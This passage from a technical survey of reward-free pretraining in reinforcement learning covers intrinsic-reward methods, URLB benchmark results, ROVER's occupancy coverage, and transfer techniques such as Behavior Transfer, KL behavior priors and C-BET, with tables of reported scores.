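One family rewards prediction errors. Random network distillation (RND) uses a network $\tilde g$ with random weights that never change and a second network $g$ that learns to reproduce its outputs:

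$$r_{\text{RND}} = \lVert g(s,a) - \tilde g(s,a) \rVert^2$$

The second network becomes accurate in places the agent visits often, so the error is largest in unfamiliar ones. Two related methods predict the next state instead. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) rewards the agent for the error in that prediction, while Disagreement trains five predictors and rewards the variance among them. ICM and RND can suffer from the "noisy TV" problem, in which a source of randomness, such as a screen of static, stays unpredictable, so the agent keeps watching it indefinitely. Disagreement is less vulnerable because its predictors converge on the same prediction after enough experience of the static.

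Another family rewards the agent for spreading its visits widely, which raises the entropy of the states it visits. Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, introduced Active Pre-Training (APT), which turns each state into a vector $z$ of $n$ features and measures how far it lies from its $k$ nearest neighbors $z^{(j)}$ in a batch of past experience:

$$r_{\text{APT}} = \log\Big(1 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert z - z^{(j)} \rVert^{n}\Big)$$

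A state whose features are far from those of its neighbors is in a little-explored region, so the agent gets a higher intrinsic reward for reaching it. This avoids estimating the probability of every possible image, but it works only if distances between features reflect meaningful differences between states.

The remaining family, skill discovery, trains one policy to behave in many distinct ways. In DIAYN (short for "Diversity Is All You Need"), the policy receives a randomly chosen skill label $w$, and a classifier $q$ tries to guess the label from the states the agent visits. The reward, as Xie and colleagues write it, is

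$$r_{\text{DIAYN}} = \log q(w \mid s) - \log p(w)$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability of choosing that label. Maximizing this reward raises a lower bound on the mutual information between labels and states, $I(s;w) = H(w) - H(w \mid s)$, which measures how much a state reveals about the label. With 16 equally likely labels, the reward is 0 when the classifier's guess is no better than chance and log 16 ≈ 2.77 when it is certain and correct. Nothing in the formula requires the agent to travel far, so 16 recognizable postures would earn the maximum.

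### The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark

Laskin and colleagues built the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB) to compare eight such methods under the same conditions. It has three simulated robots with four tasks each. Walker, a two-legged robot confined to a vertical plane, has to stand, walk, run or flip. Quadruped, a four-legged robot that moves in three dimensions, has to stand, walk, run or jump. Jaco, a robot arm with a three-fingered gripper, has to reach a different position in each of its four tasks.

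Each agent pretrains for up to 2 million steps on an intrinsic reward and then fine-tunes for 100,000 steps on one task. All the methods use the same learning algorithm, which is DDPG (an actor-critic method with a deterministic policy) or, for images, a version of it called DrQ-v2. Fine-tuning keeps the actor, the critic and any image encoder but empties the replay buffer. Laskin and colleagues ran every combination with ten random seeds.

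The reference score for a task comes from the same algorithm after 2 million steps of ordinary training on that task. Laskin and colleagues consider the benchmark solved if fine-tuned agents match this score. None of the eight methods did so on most tasks, and the best reached 40–70% of it. This is a demanding standard, because the reference agent receives the task reward for 20 times as many steps. A better test of whether pretraining helped is an agent trained from scratch for the same 100,000 steps. The table shows scores for one task per robot after 2 million steps of pretraining:

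| Task and input | From scratch | RND | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk, from states | 748 | 828 | 782 |
| Quadruped, walk, from states | 229 | 826 | 721 |
| Jaco, reach bottom left, from states | 72 | 101 | 134 |
| Walker, walk, from pixels | 141 | 321 | 424 |
| Quadruped, walk, from pixels | 151 | 294 | 145 |
| Jaco, reach bottom left, from pixels | 23 | 39 | 106 |

The Quadruped result from states is strong evidence that a model-free agent can transfer what it learns to a new reward. Pretraining with RND, which never rewarded walking, raised the score from 229 to 826. This benefit took more than 100,000 steps of pretraining to develop. At that point, the RND agent scored 229, the same as the agent trained from scratch.

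Longer pretraining mostly hurt the robot arm's performance. When the arm had to reach the bottom right using states as input, seven of the eight methods scored lower after 2 million steps of pretraining than after 100,000. RND's score fell from 161 to 100, below the 117 achieved by training from scratch. Laskin and colleagues plotted 18 curves across the benchmark, one for each combination of method family, robot and type of input, and in nine of them fine-tuned performance stayed flat or fell as pretraining lengthened. They regard this as potentially the biggest drawback of the methods, because more experience doesn't reliably produce a better starting point.

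Skill discovery did worst overall. Laskin and colleagues suspect that its skill labels were too small, with 16 options in DIAYN and 4 or 10 numbers in the other two methods. Another possible reason is that fixed-length episodes continue after a robot falls, so the easiest skills to tell apart may be different ways of lying on the ground. This could explain the results for the walking robots, but not DIAYN's failure on the arm, which cannot fall over. After 2 million steps of pretraining from states, DIAYN scored between 11 and 31 on three of the arm's tasks, compared with 94 to 117 for training from scratch.

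None of these results shows directly why pretraining can hurt. A policy suited to the old reward, a critic with the wrong values and a network that has lost plasticity could each make performance fall with longer pretraining. The benchmark has no same-task control to help separate these causes.

### Learned features and learned behavior

Laskin and colleagues test states and pixels separately because pretraining can improve both an agent's behavior and its visual features. An agent that receives states gets physical quantities such as joint positions, which already describe the robot almost perfectly, so any benefit of pretraining should come mainly from learned behavior. An agent that receives pixels must also learn features that extract this information from the images.

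Pretraining seems to have helped Walker and Quadruped in different ways. Pretraining with Disagreement tripled Walker's walking score with pixel inputs but barely changed it with state inputs, so Walker seems to have gained mostly from better visual features. Quadruped improved greatly with state inputs, so pretraining probably taught it to balance and move, which an agent trained from scratch could not learn in 100,000 steps.

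The separation isn't perfect, because networks that receive states still compute features in their hidden layers, and fine-tuning keeps the critic as well as the policy. Better-scaled weights could also account for some of the gain. But the comparison shows that a single overall conclusion about pretraining can mislead, since training from scratch was competitive with most of the methods when agents received states and much weaker when they received pixels.

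Exploration was also harder from pixels. Most methods performed 20–50% worse from pixels than from states, with the same robots and intrinsic rewards. APT was one of the two leading methods from states, but after 2 million steps of pretraining from pixels, it scored below training from scratch on all eight Walker and Quadruped tasks.

Liu and Abbeel's own experiments gave the opposite result. After 5 million steps of pretraining from pixels, APT learned faster than an agent trained from scratch on every control task they tested. Their version learned its features by contrastive learning, which trains a network to match two altered copies of the same image, while URLB's version learned them by predicting the robot's movements. The two studies also differ in the length of pretraining and the underlying algorithm, so the features may not be the only reason for the different results. Still, APT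 uses distances between features to measure novelty, so poor features could easily lead it to explore the wrong kind of novelty.

### The mismatch in reward scale

Liu and Abbeel propose another reason for weak transfer, a mismatch in reward scale. A critic trained on an intrinsic reward learns values on that reward's scale, and their fine-tuning method works best when the task reward has a similar scale. Suppose a DIAYN agent receives the maximum intrinsic reward of 2.77 on every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its critic learns values of about 277. If the new task gives a reward of at most 1 per step, no true value for that task can exceed 100. Early in fine-tuning, the agent may abandon behavior that was already good for the task, as the corridor agent did when both exit rewards shrank by the same factor.

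On 26 Atari games, APT trained for 250 million steps without the game's reward and then for 100,000 steps with it. Its median score was 47.5% of human performance, compared with 26.8% for the same base algorithm trained from scratch. But VISR, a skill-discovery method that adapts by estimating how much each feature is worth under the new reward, did better in games with frequent rewards. Liu and Abbeel suspect that the difference in scale between the pretraining reward and the game's reward held APT back in these games. They suggest normalizing the rewards adaptively, or reinitializing the heads of the actor and critic when the scales are very different.

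Liu and Abbeel tested new heads in five Atari games with three seeds each, and keeping the pretrained heads usually worked better. In Alien, the average score was 2,615 with the pretrained heads and 1,755 with new ones. The averages were 2,827 and 1,725 in Ms. Pac-Man, and 29.9 and 15.2 in Freeway. Liu and Abbeel report an advantage for the pretrained heads in four of the five games, although their printed averages favor those heads in all five. The exception may be Q*bert, where the printed score of 17,671 for the pretrained heads looks like a misprint.

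This doesn't rule out a scale problem, because new heads also discard the old exploratory behavior, and losing that behavior may do more harm than badly scaled values. A cleaner test would rescale the critic's outputs to match the new reward and leave the policy unchanged.

*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia et al., 2022) tested the actor and critic separately, using the model-based agent Dreamer pretrained with many different intrinsic rewards. Keeping the pretrained critic lowered performance consistently on the new tasks. Keeping the actor helped slightly on Walker and greatly on Quadruped, but lowered performance on Jaco.

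The result for the critic seems to contradict the experiments on 100 pairs of robot tasks, in which the critic was the most useful part to keep. The results may differ because Rajeswar and colleagues copied the whole critic, including its head, after training it on a reward with a different scale and purpose. In the robot experiments, the critic worked best with a new head, and both rewards came from similar manipulation tasks. Dreamer's world model also supplies features to the critic, so there was less to gain from keeping the critic's own layers.

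The actor's results depend on how the task gives rewards. Walker and Quadruped receive frequent rewards that can guide an active policy towards the right movement. Jaco receives reward only near its target, and Rajeswar and colleagues suggest that a policy trained to move far from the starting position may keep missing it. A policy trained only to explore can therefore learn habits specific to its old goal and explore badly for a particular task.

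They also gave some agents advance knowledge of the task reward, so that those agents could learn to predict it during pretraining. This made little difference for Walker and Quadruped but helped with the Jaco arm, so part of the difficulty with the arm was finding out where the reward was, rather than learning how to move there.

### Later results on the benchmark

Rajeswar and colleagues came close to solving the pixel version of URLB, with an average of 93.6% of the reference scores. Their comparison with earlier agents shows how much of the improvement depends on having a model:

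| Agent | Type | Pretrained | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | Model-free | No | 17.7% |
| Disagreement | Model-free | Yes | 39.0% |
| DreamerV2 | Model-based | No | 28.2% |
| Plan2Explore | Model-based | Yes | 76.6% |
| Rajeswar and colleagues' full method | Model-based | Yes | 93.6% |

Plan2Explore applies the idea behind Disagreement to Dreamer. Pretraining with this kind of reward added about 21 percentage points for a model-free agent and 48 for a model-based one. The full method also discards the old critic in every case, discards the actor for Jaco, and plans with the model while acting. In its average, high scores on tasks such as the Walker flip (938 against a reference of 799) offset weaker ones such as Quadruped running (642 against a reference of 888).

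Rajeswar and colleagues explain the gap by noting that every pretrained part of a model-free agent learns from the intrinsic reward, whereas a world model learns the dynamics, which don't change with the reward. This is a good reason to expect world models to have an advantage, but model-free networks can also keep something useful, as RND's results with Quadruped show.

Model-free methods have improved too. *CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrastive Intrinsic Control, a skill-discovery method that also rewards diverse behavior directly. On URLB, it adapted 1.79 times as well as earlier skill-discovery methods and 1.18 times as well as the next best exploration method. This supports the view that earlier skill methods explored too little. *SEMDICE* (2025) presents a way to maximize state entropy from stored experience. It reports the highest entropy on all three URLB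 robots and suggests that the method also gave fine-tuning a good initial policy. Skill discovery and exploration can still conflict, and *AMPED* (2025) proposes a way to balance them.

The advantage from pretraining can also last much longer than 100,000 steps. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes ULEE, in which an agent sets its own goals during pretraining. When fine-tuned on 2,048 environments for up to 1 billion steps, ULEE outperformed both DIAYN and training from scratch throughout. Scores at the 20th percentile also rose, so the gain was not confined to easy tasks. However, the environments came from a separate evaluation set, so this experiment isolates the change of reward less cleanly than URLB does.

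The main criticism of URLB, made by Rajeswar and colleagues, is that the environment is almost identical before and after the reward changes, while real robots also face new conditions. They call for benchmarks that vary the images and dynamics. However, this similarity is an advantage for studying a change of reward. Laskin and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are much simpler than real robotics and that fine-tuning is only one way to judge pretraining.

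Some recent work uses URLB's robots without fine-tuning. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a fourth robot, Cheetah, for a total of 16 tasks, and tests zero-shot performance after training on the ExORL datasets of reward-free exploration. Scores from such tests are not comparable with the original URLB scores. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) notes that earlier work on zero-shot agents reported inconsistent numbers even on the same benchmarks.

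### Diverse experience and a narrow final policy

In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (June 2026) point out another possible cause of weak transfer. An agent may visit a wide range of states during pretraining and fill its replay buffer with diverse data, but finish with a policy that reaches few of those states, and this policy is what gets fine-tuned.

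They tested RND, APT, CIC and two other exploration methods in a grid world of 129 cells, where narrow corridors connect a central room to several others. For each method, they compared all the data collected during pretraining to 50 episodes from a saved policy. Several methods explored different rooms over the course of training, but the saved policies often concentrated on one region at a time.

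The changing reward explains this pattern. RND rewards the agent for visiting a new room until its predictor becomes accurate there, and the agent then moves on to other rooms. The predictor may later become inaccurate in the first room again, which leads the agent to return. APT has a similar problem because the set of thinly explored states changes as the buffer fills. CIC can switch between skills, but nothing requires the skills together to cover all the rooms evenly.

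This could also help explain why longer pretraining often failed to help on URLB. Fine-tuning there starts from the latest policy with an empty buffer, so the agent can reuse skills from earlier stages only if its networks have retained them. The grid experiments don't establish that the same thing happens with simulated robots.

Pratticò and colleagues' own method, ROVER, trains a single policy to cover the whole environment. It starts from the policy's discounted occupancy, which is the share of time the policy spends in each state $x$, with earlier steps counting more:

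$$d^{\pi}(x) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P_{\pi}(x_t = x)$$

In a small environment with separate states, ROVER minimizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x d^{\pi}(x)^2$$

This sum is smallest when the occupancy is as even as possible. In a grid of 100 cells, an even occupancy gives 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. A policy that spreads its time evenly over one room of 25 cells gives 25 × 0.04² = 0.04. Unlike a novelty reward, this target doesn't fall when the agent has seen a state before, so training doesn't push the policy to abandon familiar rooms. With images, ROVER measures the similarity of learned features instead of counting cells, and the policy spreads out over those features.

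ROVER estimates the occupancy with a learned model of the dynamics. For unfamiliar actions, the model predicts a value close to zero, which the objective would score as excellent coverage. ROVER therefore sends these predictions to an imaginary "sink" state and penalizes time spent there. When the experimenters kept only the latest batch of data, a version without the sink kept moving back and forth among the first few rooms. The sink mattered less with large batches from a normal buffer, where coverage was still rapid with the penalty set to zero.

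Only pretraining uses the model. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained policy, and also the encoder when the inputs are images, and uses a model-free algorithm. In a maze and a row of five rooms, ROVER covered every state sooner than the other methods. Its final policy could cover the environment again with about a tenth of the samples.

To measure transfer, Pratticò and colleagues gave the agent a reward of −1 per step until it reached a goal. In a grid of two rooms, DDPG learned faster and performed better at the end when it started from ROVER's policy than when it started from scratch or from RND, APT, CIC or a related coverage method. In the five-room grid, training from scratch became much slower as the goal moved farther away, while distance made little difference to agents that started from ROVER. Each cell had a separate input in these tests, so shared visual features could not explain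 the gain. ROVER also sped up learning from images with both DDPG and SAC.

The experimenters also replaced the sparse reward with the negative distance to the goal, so the agent could tell on every step whether it was getting closer. ROVER then no longer gave a significant advantage when the agent received a separate input for each cell, but it still sped up learning considerably when the agent received images. This suggests that the pretrained policy helps mainly by finding rare rewards, while the pretrained encoder helps even when rewards are easy to find. The experimenters did not transfer the encoder without the policy, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

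They also discarded the policies and trained new agents on the stored data alone, adding the rewards afterwards. With CQL, an algorithm designed for fixed datasets, agents learned to reach the farthest of the five rooms only from ROVER's data. With DDPG, CIC's data gave better average results for the distant goals. In the two-room grid, agents trained with CQL on data from RND or APT failed to reach the second room, and their average scores were lower than those of agents trained on data from random actions. A buffer can therefore cover many states and still lack the connected paths that an agent needs to learn from.

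ROVER's pretraining takes from 2,800 steps in a grid of 43 cells to 10,800 steps in a grid of 153 cells, or a nearly constant 63 to 74 steps per possible goal. Counting steps per goal is fair if one policy will serve many tasks. For a single task, all the pretraining steps count, and learning from scratch may take fewer steps when the goal is close.

The evidence for ROVER is still limited to small grid worlds with four actions. Pratticò and colleagues designed them with bottlenecks that expose the weaknesses of other methods, and present the experiments as a diagnosis rather than a general benchmark. It is not yet known whether a single policy can cover the much larger set of positions and movements available to a robot.

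### Agents built to accept any reward

Some agents learn a whole family of policies during pretraining and choose one when they receive a reward function, with no further training. These behavioral foundation models represent a reward as a vector $z$, usually by fitting the reward as a weighted sum of learned state features, and then run the policy $\pi_z$ trained for that vector. The chosen policy is often good but not optimal. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, tested four such models on 64 tasks and found that each already contained better policies than the one it selected. Searching over $z$ without changing the policy network improved performance by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes, so much of the gap to optimal performance in these agents comes from selecting the wrong policy for the new reward. Fine-tuning the whole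 policy network usually caused a sharp initial drop, and on a simulated humanoid the agents soon lost their skill and did not quickly recover it. The only method that improved steadily on every robot needed to reset the simulation to chosen states, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

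## Using a pretrained policy to explore for a new reward

Fine-tuning changes the old policy from the start, so the agent can lose useful behavior before that behavior leads it to any of the new reward. To avoid this, an agent can keep a frozen copy of the old policy and train a separate policy on the new task. The frozen copy serves as an exploration prior, choosing or biasing some of the actions, and the new policy learns from the results. Even the simplest version, in which an old policy gathers SAC's first 10,000 steps of data, helped on the robot-arm tasks. The methods below use the old policy for much longer.

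### Random actions and a policy that walks to doors

Suppose a hallway has five doors, ten steps apart. The agent starts at the leftmost door, and the new reward is at the rightmost one, 40 steps away. If the agent steps left or right at random, turning back whenever it reaches the left end, it needs 40² = 1,600 steps on average to reach the reward. If it instead uses an old policy that picks a neighboring door at random and walks to it, each move covers ten steps, so it needs 4² = 16 moves on average, or 160 steps.

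The difference is far larger when episodes are short. With a limit of 100 steps, random actions reach the reward in about one in 9,000 episodes, while the door policy reaches it in 45%.

The door policy has no information about which door has the reward, and it is a poor solution to the new task, since a direct walk takes only 40 steps. But an off-policy algorithm such as DQN can learn the direct route from data the door policy collects, and then no longer needs that policy. PPO learns from the actions of its current policy, so it cannot use another policy's data as freely. It would need a method that builds the old policy into the new one or into its objective.

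The pretrained policy helps only if its behavior leads to the new reward. If the new task rewarded standing still for 20 steps in the middle of the hallway, the door policy would pass the right spot many times without getting any reward.

### Behavior Transfer

*Beyond Fine-Tuning* (Campos, Sprechmann et al., 2021) introduced Behavior Transfer, which uses a frozen policy in two ways while a new agent learns the task. The method builds on R2D2, a descendant of DQN that has a memory and collects data with many copies of the agent at once.

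The first use is the exploratory flight, in which the agent follows the old policy for $n$ steps. On any step, the agent starts a flight with a small probability of at most 0.1. It draws $n$ from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of length $n$ is proportional to $1/n^2$. About 61% of flights last a single step, but roughly one in 165 lasts more than 100 steps. These long flights can carry the agent through a whole sequence of rooms. Between flights, the agent follows its own value estimates and occasionally takes a random action, so it can still try things the old policy never does.

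The second use is an extra action, $a^+$, which means "do what the old policy would do here." In a game with 18 actions, the new network outputs 19 values. If the agent selects $a^+$, the old policy supplies an ordinary action $a'$, and the agent takes it for that one step. The agent chooses $a^+$ when it expects a high return from it, whereas flights begin without regard to expected return.

Because $a^+$ and $a'$ had the same effect, training moves both $Q(s,a^+)$ and $Q(s,a')$ towards the same target. In its one-step form, this is

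$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'' \in A \cup \{a^+\}} Q(s', a'')$$

where $A$ is the ordinary set of actions. The agent therefore learns the value of the specific action as well as the value of deferring to the old policy. It can later choose $a'$ directly, or choose something better. In the experiments, agents used $a^+$ more often early in training and then gradually less as their own policies improved. Campos and colleagues suggest that the old policy takes many detours between rewards, which the new one learns to cut out.

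The reward function stays the same throughout, so the old policy affects what data the agent collects without changing what counts as success. Unlike in fine-tuning, the old and new networks can use different architectures and learning algorithms.

### Pretraining with Never Give Up

The old policy in these experiments came from reward-free training on Atari games, with an intrinsic reward called Never Give Up (NGU). Novelty rewards often fade as places become familiar, and Pratticò and colleagues found that the final policy may then cover only a small region. NGU addresses this by combining novelty within an episode with novelty over the whole of training:

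$$r^{\text{NGU}}_t = r^{\text{episodic}}_t \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\}, L\}$$

The episodic part is high when the current state differs from those the agent has visited in the same episode. The agent clears its memory of visited states when a new episode begins, so it is rewarded again for visiting a room it has seen in earlier episodes. The factor $\alpha_t$ is a normalized RND error, which raises the reward for states that are new over the whole of training. The multiplier stays between 1 and a limit $L$. NGU compares states using features from a network that predicts which action the agent took, and these features mostly leave out things the agent cannot control.

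Campos and colleagues pretrained for up to 16 billion frames, compared with about 1 billion in earlier work. The NGU policy reached a median of 82% of human performance across 57 games without training on any game's score, and it beat random play in 52 of them. Exploration evidently overlaps a lot with what game designers reward, so good transfer on the standard games could simply reflect that overlap.

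### Fine-tuning, Behavior Transfer and both together

The researchers trained agents for 5 billion frames on each game's score, with three random seeds. The table gives median scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human performance. The hard-exploration games are six games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

| Weights copied from the old network | All 57 games | All games, with Behavior Transfer | Hard exploration | Hard exploration, with Behavior Transfer |
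|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 490 | 539 | 32 | 193 |
| All but the output layers | 669 | 626 | 109 | 200 |
| All (fine-tuning) | 508 | 530 | 105 | 168 |

In the hard-exploration games, exploring with a frozen pretrained policy helped more than copying its weights. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained from scratch scored 1,478 and a fine-tuned agent scored 2,500. With Behavior Transfer, an agent that started from random weights but explored with the frozen policy scored 12,087. Both transfer methods used the same pretrained network, so most of its potential benefit was lost when fine-tuning changed its weights.

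Some of the gain comes from persistence rather than from the old policy's skill. A control agent that made the same kind of flights, but repeated one random action throughout each, had a median of 104 in the hard-exploration games. That is still well below 193, although a median over six games with three seeds each is a rough measure.

Copied weights mattered more in games with frequent rewards, which make up most of the Atari games. They sped up early learning, and copying everything except the output layers gave the best overall median, 669. Adding Behavior Transfer to those weights lowered the median to 626 but helped in the games where the agent did worst, raising the 5th percentile from 54 to 94. In some games, Behavior Transfer lowered the score of an agent trained from scratch, from 188,772 to 86,606 in Seaquest and from 6,056 to 1,485 in James Bond.

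Discarding the output layers worked better than keeping them, whereas Liu and Abbeel mostly found the opposite with APT. They allowed only 100,000 steps of training on the game's reward, so an agent with new output layers had little time to recover the lost behavior. An agent trained for 5 billion frames has plenty of time, and keeping the old output layers may then mainly preserve unhelpful behavior. Campos and colleagues similarly suggest that features are more robust than a complete policy when the old and new goals differ.

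Both parts of Behavior Transfer contributed. On 12 games, the median was 196 without the method, 224 with either part alone and 368 with both.

### Tests with a misaligned old policy

Campos and colleagues changed the scoring rules of two games, but not their dynamics or images, to test whether the pretrained policy was useful only because it already played well. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent normally earns points for eating dots. In the new versions, it earned points only for eating vulnerable ghosts, and dots were worth either nothing (easy) or −10 each (hard). In Hero, it earned 1,000 points for rescuing a miner, and blasting through a wall was worth either nothing or −300. They used the same pretrained policy for every version of a game.

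| Game and reward | Old policy alone | From scratch | Fine-tuned | Behavior Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, original | 1,360 | 11,407 | 8,359 | 10,984 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, ghosts only | 146 | 8,375 | 8,356 | 8,789 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, dots penalized | −898 | 2,836 | 1,891 | 7,868 |
| Hero, original | 9,298 | 43,762 | 46,848 | 42,675 |
| Hero, miners only | 1,351 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,665 |
| Hero, blasting penalized | −1,473 | 2,677 | 700 | 3,547 |

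The two hard versions are among the cleanest tests of transfer to a new reward. The old policy scored below zero, and fine-tuning it gave a worse average than training from scratch, although this gap is clear only in Hero because the fine-tuned scores in Ms. Pac-Man varied so much between seeds. When the same network was frozen and used to explore, the final score was nearly three times that of training from scratch in Ms. Pac-Man and a third higher in Hero. This suggests that the network's skills could help with the new goal, although an experimenter who saw only the first two results could reasonably conclude that they were tied to the old one.

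These rewards are hard to learn from because they are deceptive. An agent trained from scratch loses points whenever it moves through dots or blasts a wall, so it learns to avoid the actions that would lead it to ghosts or miners. The pretrained policy keeps taking these actions despite the losses, and the new agent eventually finds the larger rewards. Because its behavior still leads towards the goal, these experiments don't test transfer to a task that requires the opposite behavior. With the original rewards, where exploration is easier, Behavior Transfer gave no advantage over training from scratch in either game.

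The researchers also compared the agents after equal amounts of data on the new reward, without counting pretraining. Pretraining could last more than three times as long as the training that followed, and the agents trained from scratch did not get that extra time. The researchers argue that one pretrained policy can serve many tasks, so pretraining does not have to be repeated for each one.

Behavior Transfer uses only one old policy and assumes that it does something sensible from whatever state a flight begins in. *K-Myriad* (2026) instead trains a collection of policies in parallel to explore in different ways. When a reward arrives, it evaluates which policies are best aligned with the task and learns from those. In a maze with two pretrained policies that favor different regions, the better starting policy depends on where the goal is. The paper presents this selection rule only as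 a simple demonstration.

*ADEPT* (2026) transfers behavior between networks with different inputs. A teacher policy first learns with PPO to move objects into given poses. A new policy with partly different observations then acts in the new task's environment and is trained to imitate the actions the teacher would have chosen. After this warm start, it learns the new task. The copying happens only at the start, so later training can change the copied behavior, which it couldn't do if the policy were frozen.

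### A penalty for departing from a prior policy

Instead of letting the old policy act, an agent can pay a price for acting differently from it. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy $\pi$ alongside a prior policy $\pi_0$ and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)]\big)\Big]$$

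The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\right]$$

If the policy always takes an action that has probability 0.9 under the prior, the penalty is 0.105α per step, compared with 4.6α if that probability is 0.01. With a uniform prior, the penalty reduces to SAC's entropy bonus, apart from a constant.

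For a fixed prior, the best policy reweights the prior's actions according to their value:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

Suppose the prior assigns probability 0.9 to going to a door and 0.1 to going to a window, but the window is worth 1 more under the new reward. The agent chooses the window only 23% of the time with α = 1, and 94% of the time with α = 0.2. If the prior assigned the window zero probability, the agent would never go there, whatever the reward.

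Unlike Behavior Transfer, this method adds a penalty to the objective. Because the penalty isn't potential-based shaping, it can change which policy is best, and a strong penalty can permanently bias the agent towards its old behavior. The prior should therefore reflect the old goal as little as possible.

### Limiting what the prior can see

Tirumala and colleagues remove the old goal from the prior by limiting its inputs. The policy receives every input, including the current target. The prior learns to imitate the policy but receives only some of the inputs, such as the positions and velocities of the robot's joints. Without the target, the prior can at best predict a mixture of what the policy does across all targets. It therefore keeps only the behavior that the targets have in common, which for a legged robot is mostly its gait.

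They checked this on a simulated humanoid that follows a moving target. The policy stayed close to the prior while the humanoid walked towards a target. The KL divergence between the two jumped whenever the target changed and the humanoid had to turn, then fell again once it had turned. On its own, the prior walked forwards with occasional sharp turns. The prior had evidently learned how to walk, and the policy departed from it mainly to steer.

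The behavior a prior produces depends on its inputs. In another task, a four-legged robot had to push a box to one target and then walk to another, earning 10 points for each part and a bonus of 50 for both. Many agents learned to walk to the second target but never discovered the reward for moving the box. A prior given only joint data made the robot wander without direction, and one also given the targets made it walk between them. A prior given data on the joints and the box made the robot push the box around, and the agent learned fastest with this prior. A prior given all the inputs copies the policy and helps much less.

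The best inputs for the prior depend on the next task. Tirumala and colleagues point out that if touching the box were later penalized, a prior given information about the box would be a worse choice than one given information about the targets. The designer therefore has to guess which parts of the old behavior will be useful again. Hiding the target from the prior works only if the target's location varied across the old tasks. If it had always been in the same place, the prior could have learned to walk there without being given its location.

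In those experiments, the prior and the policy learned together on one task. For transfer, the researchers instead trained a prior on one task, froze it and used it to regularize a new policy on another. In the test closest to changing only the reward, a ball-shaped robot learned to push one of two boxes to a target, then had to push the two boxes together. A simple prior slowed learning on the new task, but performance improved when the researchers left out copies of this prior that had done badly on the original task. The slowdown therefore came at least partly from poor priors rather than the change of goal.

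A prior with two levels sped up learning considerably. Its upper level outputs an internal command, and its lower level turns the command into movement. The new agent keeps the lower level frozen and learns only which commands to output. This structure also solves a problem with simple priors, which describe each action by a single average and a spread. If some goals require steering left (−1) and others steering right (+1), a simple prior centers on 0, which is wrong for all of them. On a related task with one box, the two-level prior described the policy's behavior much better, with an average KL divergence between policy and prior of 2.64, compared with 11.35 for the simple prior.

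Frozen skills can also limit final performance. When the four-legged robot had to jump over gaps of different widths, an agent with a frozen lower level did worse in the end than one that could learn new movements. Walking was enough to cross the small gaps but not the large ones. This task changed the terrain as well as the reward.

In a test where an agent had to visit four targets in order, Tirumala and colleagues started the new policy from the prior's weights but trained its critic from scratch. Performance dropped at first in every version. They attribute the drop to the untrained critic, since their algorithm depends on accurate values to guide the policy. Keeping a good policy close to its prior does not fully prevent an untrained critic from making it worse.

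### Adding the scores of two policies

Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, build the old policy directly into the new one. Their method, Change-Based Exploration Transfer (C-BET), first trains a policy to explore. That policy computes a score $f_i(s,a)$ for every action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and scales the results to sum to 1. On a new task, the agent learns a second set of scores, $f_e$, and acts according to the sum:

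$$\pi(a \mid s) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f_e(s,a) + f_i(s,a)\big)$$

The old scores stay fixed. Early in training, the new scores are small and random, so the agent mostly explores as before. As it finds rewards, the new scores grow and outweigh the old ones. Adding the scores amounts to multiplying the old probabilities by $\exp(f_e)$, which has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty. But C-BET's objective has no such penalty, so nothing in it discourages the new scores from outgrowing the old ones. The agent also learns a new value function from the task reward alone. Parisi and colleagues did not carry over the old one, so that the values would stay accurate for the new task.

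For pretraining, C-BET rewards rare states and rare changes:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N(s') + N(c)}$$

$N(s')$ counts visits to the new state, and $N(c)$ counts how often the agent has caused the same change in its surroundings. Bumping into a wall changes nothing and soon earns little, while opening a locked door earns more because it is rare, since the agent must first fetch the key. The agent resets these counts at random times to keep the reward from fading to zero.

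Parisi and colleagues do not reset the counts at the start of each episode because resetting can permanently favor some routes. Suppose one path from the start leads to two states that the agent can alternate between, and another leads to a single dead end. If the counts reset every episode, the pair always yields more reward, and the agent never learns to visit the dead end. NGU empties its memory between episodes, so its episodic reward could have a similar bias.

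The main tests used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors, boxes and balls. The agent explored three of them without a task and then learned tasks in ten, seven of which were new. The layouts and objects changed along with the reward, so these tests measure transfer to new environments as well as to a new reward. C-BET transferred best, and in most of the environments it was nearly optimal from the start.

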